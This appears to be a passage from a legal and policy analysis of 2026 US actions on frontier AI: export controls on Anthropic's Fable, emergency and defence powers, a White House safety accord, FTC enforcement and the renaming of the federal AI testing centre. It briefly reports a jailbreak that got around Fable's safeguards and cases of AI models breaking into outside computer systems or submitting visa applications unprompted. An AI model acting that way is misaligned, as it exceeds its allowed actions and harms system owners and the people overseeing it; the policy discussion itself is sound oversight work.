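The available evidence suggests that the centre's findings did not prompt the order. According to Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, Amazon found the jailbreak and White House officials consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings. Kessler gave a different account in July, telling the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation" of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and cited the US centre.

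Kessler's answer shows which office is supposed to assess models, but not whether the centre recommended an export control or assessed this jailbreak before Lutnick signed the letter. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, had asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) which technical evaluations supported the order, who had prepared them, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They requested answers by 26 June, but no reply appears to be public.

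The centre may have had more influence on the decision to lift the order. It took part in the talks, and Lutnick cited an evaluation when he withdrew the controls. But he attributed the evaluation to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so even this influence is uncertain.

### The dispute over the safeguards

The government's case starts from Anthropic's repeated warnings that models of this class were too dangerous for the general public because of their hacking skills. Anthropic relied on safeguards when it released Fable, so officials could reasonably treat a way around them as serious. The company that warned of the problem also had a financial stake in Anthropic's success. White House officials believed they had "proof" after consulting the National Security Agency.

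Officials also say they tried persuasion first. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied the order had any connection to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable's release would be the first test of the new executive order. A senior official said in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had not taken the request for fixes seriously enough.

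Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. The company had reviewed a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. No developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so Anthropic tried to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch attackers through monitoring. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, developers could hardly release any new ones.

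Anthropic also objected to the process. The government had given it only verbal evidence, and the letter contained no details of the threat. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation. In February and March, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and told federal agencies to stop using its products (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, N.D. Cal. 2026). According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities.

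The technical dispute is mainly about whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get from other models. Sacks described the result as a working "cyber weapon", while Anthropic described it as routine. Neither Amazon's report nor the National Security Agency's view of it is public, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Anyone with the report could test Anthropic's claim by trying the same task on GPT-5.5. But Anthropic was judging its own product and had a lot to lose from a shutdown.

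Retaliation alone does not explain the episode well, because the government withdrew the order after 18 days and, two weeks after acting against Anthropic, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. But the government has not published a standard that would explain why it issued Anthropic an order when it only made a request to OpenAI. It may have treated them differently only because Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable.

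### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable is a hosted model. It runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and a user sends it a prompt over the internet and gets back an answer. The user never receives the model's weights. If a student in Paris asks Fable a question, it is not obvious that Anthropic has exported anything except the answer. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control:

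| Controlled item | Foreign nationals affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mostly Anthropic's own employees | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Users who obtain such answers | The letter restricted whole models, not particular answers |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | The bureau has traditionally treated remote use of software as outside export law |

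The bureau's past positions are the best evidence against the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites the bureau's 2016 explanation that merely potential access to technology is not a "release". The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

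The Commerce Department could point to distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers. A Chinese laboratory could ask Fable a vast number of questions and copy some of its abilities without seeing its weights, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the argument has the same weakness as one based on object code, because being able to reconstruct something with a lot of work is not the same as receiving it.

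The department could also argue that some of Fable's answers are controlled technology, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. If Fable gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, the answer might qualify. This is the government's most promising argument based on the text of the regulations, but it does not easily justify a ban on every foreign user, since most would never ask for such instructions. For that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from the rest.

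In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote use. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about powers that agencies already have. The older opinions and regulations are stronger evidence, and on an ordinary reading they favour Anthropic.

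### Whether other agencies had to be consulted

Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but that is-informed letters do not necessarily follow the same process.

Section 744.22 supports his position, since it allows the bureau to inform a company individually and does not mention other agencies. Section 4817 is stricter. It requires the president to lead an interagency process to identify emerging technologies, and that process "shall" include public notice and comment. The secretary can then impose controls, including interim ones, on technology "identified pursuant to" the process. The natural reading is that identification comes first, even for an interim control. There is no public sign that the process had identified Fable, Mythos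 or AI models in general.

The government could answer that an interim control would do little good in an emergency if it had to wait for public comments. That is a sensible policy argument, but it fits the wording poorly. The department might do better to rely on 744.22 alone, although it would then have to explain why a risk involving military intelligence in a few countries called for a worldwide licence requirement. It could argue that an agent of one of those countries can open an account anywhere.

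### What a court could review

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore never decided whether the order was lawful.

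Legion would have had a difficult case. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a company ask a court to set aside an agency decision that was unreasonable or went beyond the agency's powers. Congress removed that option for most export controls, along with the act's notice-and-comment requirements, in *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The remaining option is a narrow kind of lawsuit called ultra vires ("beyond the powers") review.

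In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) explained for the D.C. Circuit how narrowly courts review export restrictions. The Commerce Department had listed a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, barring American exports to it, because of alleged forced labour. The company pointed out that the statutory provision on such listings refers to threats like terrorism and weapons, not human rights. The court ruled that the company would probably lose. A challenger must show that the agency violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, and judges give the government extra deference on national security. The court held that the listing fell under another provision, which lets the secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the act unless the law prohibits it.

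On an ordinary reading, Anthropic's best argument is that the bureau's own regulations and opinions do not treat remote access as an export. That argument is weaker under this standard, because the court in *Changji Esquel* doubted that an agency's violation of its own regulations could support an ultra vires claim at all. The act's definition of an export also begins with the word "includes", which leaves room for a broad interpretation.

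An argument from section 4817 would fit the standard better, because the statute itself requires the technology to be identified first. The section also expressly forbids the secretary to use it to control anything protected by section 1702(b) of title 50, which covers "informational materials" such as books and films. This contradicts the *Harvard Law Review* essay, which treats export law as lacking that protection. A court would still have to accept Legion's argument that an AI model or its answers are informational materials. Even then, the government could rely on 744.22 instead.

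Constitutional claims generally do not depend on the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic could still have argued that the order punished it for its speech. In the separate supply chain case, the government had to submit the record behind its decision, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim". A judge hearing only an ultra vires claim against the export order would have had less reason to ask whether the evidence was good enough.

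| Question | The 12 June letter | Anthropic's undertakings |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | The Commerce Secretary | Anthropic, after talks with the department |
| Who had to act? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Under what authority? | Section 4817 and 15 C.F.R. 744.22, both open to dispute | The company's consent |
| What was the penalty? | Civil and criminal penalties | New export controls |
| Who could undo it? | The secretary; a court, in an extreme case | The department could release Anthropic from them |

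### The Defense Production Act

Export law applies only when there is a foreign recipient. For a model that only Americans would use, the government would need another power. Officials have already tried one, the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that the government could obtain what it needed for national defence. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) examines the three parts of the act still relevant to AI.

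Title I allows the president to make companies accept defence contracts and fulfil them before other orders. The Defense Department could conceivably use it to demand priority access to a model that a developer already sells. It is much less clear that a developer would have to create a special version without safeguards. Title I also lets the president allocate goods and services, but it allows control over general distribution in the civilian market only for scarce and critical materials. A model that a developer can offer to millions of people at once is hard to call scarce, so Title I would be a weak basis for stopping a public release.

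Under Title III, the government can offer money through grants, purchases and loan guarantees. It could pay for secure computing facilities or better safeguards, but a developer could decline the offer.

Title VII, which President Biden used in October 2023, allows the government to collect information from industry, including through testimony and inspections of books, records and property. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of their safety tests. It did not require developers to wait for approval or fix problems found in the tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on this use of the act.

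Ball and Frazier think that using Title VII to govern advanced models stretches a set of mostly administrative provisions. They also doubt that the government could use the act to make a developer hand over a model. They are probably right about the model itself, but their objection is weaker for test reports, which look much more like the business records the government already collects when it studies an industry's capacity. A future president could therefore probably revive some reporting duty, although a developer might well challenge it. The government could use the reported information to support action under another law, but Title VII would not itself authorise a ban.

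### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury Department uses it for sanctions, and its Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services. Using the act avoids one weakness of the export order, because the government can restrict a service without having to show that a user received any technology.

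The president could probably use this act to stop developers from serving named hostile governments, companies or people. A ban on all foreigners, including users in allied countries, would be harder to connect to a foreign threat. Section 1702(b) of the act also directly protects informational materials. Because the act concerns foreign interests, it would not support a general duty on American developers to submit models for testing. Ball and Frazier quickly dismiss that idea, along with a similar use of the Communications Act of 1934.

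A related order, Executive Order 13873, declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American information technology. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, it is a poor basis for the Anthropic order because it deals mainly with technology entering the country.

| Power | What it could probably compel | What it probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A licence before controlled technology reaches foreigners | Testing, or withdrawal from American users |
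| Defense Production Act, Title I | Priority for defence contracts | A general ban on releasing a model |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Reports, records and testimony | Surrender of a model, or repairs to it |
| Emergency economic powers | An end to service for named foreign governments, companies or people | Testing of models sold to Americans |

None of these powers clearly allows officials to order a developer to repair a safeguard. Lutnick obtained extra safeguards from Anthropic by cutting off its foreign users and then negotiating over their return. This approach would put much less pressure on a developer that could verify its users' nationality, because that developer could keep serving Americans while it argued with the government.

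## The September 2026 White House accord

Anthropic gave its June undertakings to get two models back on the market. On 29 September 2026, it joined five other companies in making broader safety promises at the White House, this time with no export order in force against it. President Trump also signed the accord and called it "morally binding". The accord has no penalties or enforcer, and originally had no deadlines. It could still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads the public about what it does.

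### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. The signatories were Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

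The companies were under pressure. Several had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems, and Anthropic alone had reported four such cases, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
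2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that the company fixes problems.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to have an independent audit committee, and a federally supervised board writes standards for auditors and can punish them. The accord has no such law behind it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

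Amodei, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that some of the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord.

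### Why "morally binding" is not a legal category

Courts enforce duties that come from a recognised legal source, such as a statute, a regulation or a contract. A moral duty alone is not enough. The classic American example is *Mills v. Wyman* (Massachusetts, 1825). Daniel Mills nursed a sick young man, a stranger to him, at his own expense. The young man's father then promised in writing to pay, but changed his mind. The court thought the father had a moral duty to keep his word but refused to make him pay, because Mills had provided the care before the promise was made and so had not given it in exchange.

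Although Trump signed the accord, it is not an executive order. It lists steps for companies and gives officials no instructions, and Trump published it on his social media site, Truth Social. The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, which suggests they did not think the steps were already law.

The phrase may still matter politically. A company that broke its word would embarrass a president whose administration shut down two of Anthropic's models in June. But any penalty would have to come from another legal power.

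### Could it be a contract?

People can make a contract without calling it one, so the accord's label does not settle whether it is a contract. A contract normally requires that the parties agreed to be bound, that the terms are definite enough for a judge to apply, and that each side gave something in exchange for the other's promise (known as consideration).

The accord is weak on all three requirements. Trump described it as voluntary, and the phrase "morally binding" suggests that he did not mean it to be legally binding. As for definite terms, a judge could decide whether a company had hired an auditor, but would have trouble deciding whether its internal controls were what the accord calls "robust". Courts sometimes fill such gaps by looking at trade customs, but AI auditing is too new to have many.

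The government does not appear to have promised anything in return. Trump said on the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, but at the launch of a government chatbot, not as a term of the accord. A stronger argument for a contract is that the companies exchanged promises with one another, so that Google's promise was consideration for Meta's. Google could then in theory sue Meta for failing to hire an auditor, but Google would have to show what it had lost, and it is hard to see what that would be.

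Customers would face a different obstacle, because American courts usually treat members of the public as incidental beneficiaries of a government agreement, who cannot sue to enforce it. A hospital might instead argue that it relied on the promised audit when it bought a model. Courts sometimes enforce a promise for that reason, even without consideration, but the promise must be clear enough that relying on it was reasonable. The developer would probably also point to a standard clause in its sales contract excluding promises made outside it. The accord is therefore almost certainly not a contract, and no company or official appears to have argued that it is.

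### The deadline for hiring auditors

Trump said in September that he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the administration had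 still not explained how it would monitor the companies.

The task force's leaders met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. The White House published them that evening on X, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company should have by then | Date |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
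| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with a timetable, for building its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum in-house standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent directors (a goal only) | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines did not change the accord's legal status. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still called it "nonbinding". Setting a deadline does not give a task force power over private companies, and the White House announced no penalty for missing one. The promises also vary in strength. According to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "agreed" to hire auditors and "committed" to having internal standards, but they only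 "will aim to" hold the board meeting. A company that tried but failed to hold the meeting in January would therefore not have broken its promise.

The order of the dates is odd, because an auditor could start work a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against. The auditor's task has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but under the December statement, companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which is a different and probably harder job. Controls could work as designed and still miss a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to look for. There is also no deadline for finishing the audits, so a contract signed on 31 December would meet the hiring deadline even if the audit took years.

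The six companies accepted the dates, according to the White House. None appears to have publicly objected or named the auditor it will use. Agreeing required fairly little of them, since they choose their own auditors and have no published duty to release the results.

The task force has used stricter language than its powers support. In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders told companies to report and fix such behaviour at once and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They do not appear to have named a law that would let them punish a company. But some of them have legal powers in their other jobs, and Ferguson's are the most relevant if a company breaks its promise.

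### When breaking a promise breaks the law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the FTC set out what it must show to prove deception:

- The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
- Consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances would have been misled.
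- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer lost money.

The FTC's case against Twitter is an example. Twitter's privacy policy assured users that the company had measures in place to protect their information from unauthorised access. In January 2009 a hacker used an automated tool to guess an administrator's password, a common dictionary word in lower case, after thousands of attempts. The hacker reset users' passwords, and someone sent a false message from Barack Obama's account. A second hacker got in that April. In 2010 the FTC alleged that Twitter's assurances were deceptive because it had failed to take reasonable precautions, such as requiring strong passwords.

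Twitter settled without paying a fine. The FTC's order barred it for 20 years from misleading users about security, and required an independent assessment of its security programme every two years for ten years. Twitter paid $150 million after the government alleged in 2022 that it had broken the order by targeting ads with phone numbers and email addresses that more than 140 million users had supplied to secure their accounts.

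The first broken promise cost Twitter little money, but it put the company under an order it could be fined for violating. Section 5 usually works this way. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering consumers' money directly in court. But a company that violates an FTC order can owe just over $53,000 per violation, at the 2025 rate, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. A company that took 100 days too long to hire an auditor required by an order could owe about $5.3 million. The total can be far higher if a court counts violations by the number of users affected.

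Suppose one of the six companies tells customers on its website that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, but it has never hired one. The FTC would have a fairly strong case because the statement is false and the agency presumes that a company's express claims are material. A bank choosing between two models might well care about the claim.

The FTC would find it harder to pursue a company that simply missed the December deadline. If the company intended to hire an auditor when it signed in September and changed its mind in November, its promise was not obviously misleading when made. The FTC would have a better argument if the company kept advertising the promise after abandoning it. A company that publicly left the accord would probably be safe from then on, because section 5 prohibits deceiving people about a policy, not changing it.

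The company could also argue that it made its promise to the president, not to consumers, and that signing a political document is not advertising. The line between political statements and advertising is unsettled. In *Nike v. Kasky* (2003), about Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories, the Supreme Court agreed to consider a similar question but then dismissed the case without answering it. The FTC could avoid much of this argument by relying on what the company had told its own customers, for example in sales material, rather than on the White House's post on X.

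| Question | The accord | The December dates | An FTC order after a deceptive promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | Trump and six companies | The task force and the same companies | The FTC |
| Who had to act? | Nobody, legally | Nobody, legally | The company named in the order |
| Under what authority? | The companies' consent | The companies' consent | Section 5 |
| What was the penalty? | None | None | Just over $53,000 per violation |
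| Who could undo it? | Each company, by withdrawing | The task force and the companies | The FTC, or an appeals court |

Other laws could give the promises force in similar ways. A company that copied them into the safety framework it must publish under California's SB 53 would risk a state penalty for breaking them. It could still drop them if it published the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. Google, Meta and Nvidia also have public shareholders, who could sue if a false statement about audits misled them about the value of their shares.

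### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC was already investigating two of the signatories. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

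In a consumer protection case, the FTC normally uses a civil investigative demand, which news reports often call a subpoena. The demand can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The US centre has no comparable power.

The FTC can demand information from a company without first finding wrongdoing. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the FTC may investigate because it suspects a company is breaking the law, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not". To obtain an order without a settlement, the FTC would have to file a complaint and prove its allegations. It could also close the investigation without acting. The investigation is still a burden while it lasts, and Anthropic has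 said the process could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

The FTC's investigation began in the summer, before the companies signed the accord on 29 September, so a breach of the accord cannot have prompted it. But the FTC reportedly wants the documents it would need to compare a company's promises with its conduct, and it could later include the accord's promises in that comparison.

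Ferguson leads the FTC, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and also helps lead the task force that negotiated deadlines with them. A company might hire its auditor on time partly to stay on good terms with him, which would give the deadline some practical force. But if the FTC pursued only companies that had displeased the White House, enforcement would look selective. There is no public evidence that Ferguson has linked the investigation to the accord.

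### The 2023 commitments

The accord had a close predecessor in the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made to the Biden White House in July 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. Nvidia joined in September 2023, and 16 companies had signed by summer 2024. Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, all but xAI had therefore already promised the White House some outside testing. The 2023 commitments had no penalty for violations either, and no public FTC case appears to be based on them.

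*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies' public disclosures using a scoring guide based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was about 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so they are an imperfect guide to conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but kept its methods secret, perhaps for good security reasons, would get a low score. Still, outsiders could not distinguish it from a company that had done nothing.

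The 2026 accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who inside a company should check what, and it now has dates. But the auditors report to the company's board, and neither the accord nor the December dates appear to require the company to publish the results. An outsider grading the accord in February, as Wang and colleagues graded the 2023 commitments, could count how many of the six companies had announced an auditor but might not be able to learn what the auditors had found.

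## Three names for one US office

The auditors promised in the accord will work for the companies they audit. That leaves the US centre as the main civilian federal office that can test the same models on the public's behalf. The centre has had three names since 2023. Its stated mission changed considerably with the second name and hardly changed with the third. Neither renaming affected its legal powers.

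Other decisions in 2026 mattered more. The administration removed a director after four days, stopped the centre from publishing at least some of its findings, and began managing it from the White House. No statute sets out the centre's duties or protects its director, so little in law prevented these decisions.

### How the mission changed

President Biden's AI order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce and NIST several tasks in AI testing but did not mention an AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order and placed it inside NIST. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute continued under the same name for another four months because it rested on the department's own authority.

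On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name as Britain's institute had that February. In a Commerce Department statement, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This is a strange description, because the institute's standards were voluntary and it could not censor or regulate anyone. The department did not immediately answer when CIO Dive, a technology news site, asked how the new agency would differ from the old one.

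The table compares the institute's founding announcement and 2024 strategy with the June 2025 mission list and the one now on NIST's website.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute (2023–25) | CAISI (June 2025) | CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Advance the science of AI safety | Help industry test, use and secure commercial AI | The same, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Voluntary standards and guidelines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
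| Voluntary agreements with developers | Yes, from August 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Risks | Emerging risks and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | The same |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Not a stated task | Compare them with American ones; look for backdoors and foreign influence | The same |
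| Foreign regulation | Cooperate with other countries' institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules for American technology | The same |

The word "safety" does not appear in the 2025 list. "Demonstrable" was probably meant to exclude more speculative dangers, such as a model escaping human control. But the listed risks are only examples, and companies have since reported models that broke into outside computer systems. The centre seems to work on such dangers despite the narrower wording, since its recent publications, as listed by NIST, include key practices for responding to incidents while a company is training or evaluating a model.

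Two of the six points in the 2025 list are largely about foreign AI, and they led to the published tests of Chinese models. Opposing foreign regulation is harder to combine with testing. If the centre found that American models gave substantial help to hackers, a European regulator could cite that finding as a reason for stricter rules, which the centre is supposed to guard against when it considers them unnecessary. There is no sign that this conflict has influenced a test result, but a testing office would be better off without it.

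The changes of autumn 2026 were mostly clerical. NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" and changed two mentions of its Information Technology Laboratory, which writes much of its computer security guidance, to "NIST staff". The centre's six tasks did not change.

### What a new name changes in law

When Congress creates an office by statute, it can give the office duties, a protected budget or a director with a fixed term, and only Congress can take these away. The US centre has no such statute. Its powers come from NIST and the Secretary of Commerce, and each renaming left those powers unchanged.

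The secretary can therefore rename the centre, give it other work, merge it with another office or close it, and the president can tell the secretary to do any of these. The Administrative Procedure Act does not require public notice or comments for rules about an agency's organisation. Annual spending laws have long required the department to notify the appropriations committees of Congress 15 days before it uses reprogrammed money to relocate, reorganise or rename an office. The committees can object during that time, but the requirement gives them no veto.

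If the centre closed, section 278h-1 would still require NIST to support a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and another part of the agency would have to do the work. Testing of unreleased models is less protected because it depends on agreements that no statute requires NIST to make.

Existing agreements remain in force when the office changes its name, because the party to them is the US government, acting through NIST, much as a company still owes its debts after changing its name. The institute announced its research partnership with Scale AI in February 2025, and Scale delivered the first benchmark 20 months later, after the office had been renamed twice. The centre renegotiated its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's new policies, not because the old ones had lapsed.

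A change of mission could still end an agreement in practice. A developer that signed up for safety research might not want to take part in an assessment of international competition, and it could probably leave.

### The order on "super intelligence"

The centre's third name follows from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. He had proposed the term at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

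The order tells agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, notes that the order leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, reads the order the same way.

In technical writing, superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The order uses the term much more broadly. It adopts the definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. A program that recommends films therefore counts as "super intelligence" under the order. Trump had used the same definition for "artificial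 intelligence" in an order of January 2025, reprinted in a note to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, so the new order changes the term but not what it covers.

Trump could not have changed the statutes alone. Under the Constitution, both houses of Congress must pass the same text, and the president must then sign it or Congress must override a veto. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president cancel individual spending items and tax breaks after signing the bill that contained them. The Court held that cancelling part of a statute amounts to amending it, which a president cannot do alone, even with Congress's permission. An executive order that tried to rewrite "artificial intelligence" in the U.S. Code would have a weaker legal basis, because Congress has not given permission for such a change.

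Section 278h-1 thus still directs NIST to work on "artificial intelligence", and a court would still apply the statutory definition. State laws are also unaffected. The Texas defence refers to NIST's Generative AI Profile by name, so a company might worry about losing the defence if NIST reissued the profile with "super intelligence" in its title. A court would very probably treat the reissued document as the most recent version. If the court did not, the company could argue that the document was "another" recognised framework, which Texas also accepts.

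The renaming causes practical confusion. Wiley warns that federal vocabulary may drift away from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes, which all still use the term "AI". The change already appears in the centre's guidance. Earlier documents had labels such as NIST AI 800-4, but the current draft on uplift is NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, so a compliance officer who searches for "AI" could miss it.

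One part of the order could eventually have larger consequences. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most capable models, some duties that now apply to AI in general might narrow. Congress would be making that change, though, and the order would only have started the discussion.

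### Directors and money

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed Burns four days later, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported at the time that the Commerce Department might name a permanent successor within weeks. The department had not done so by 8 November, when ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director.

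A statute could have given the director a fixed term or limited the grounds for removal. Without such a statute, an administration that distrusts a director's former employer can choose someone else. The centre kept some well-regarded technical staff, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI. But staff at that level are less able than a permanent director to argue with a cabinet secretary.

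In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed its web text about the Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreements without explanation. The removal had no legal effect on the agreements, but it made them harder for the public to follow.

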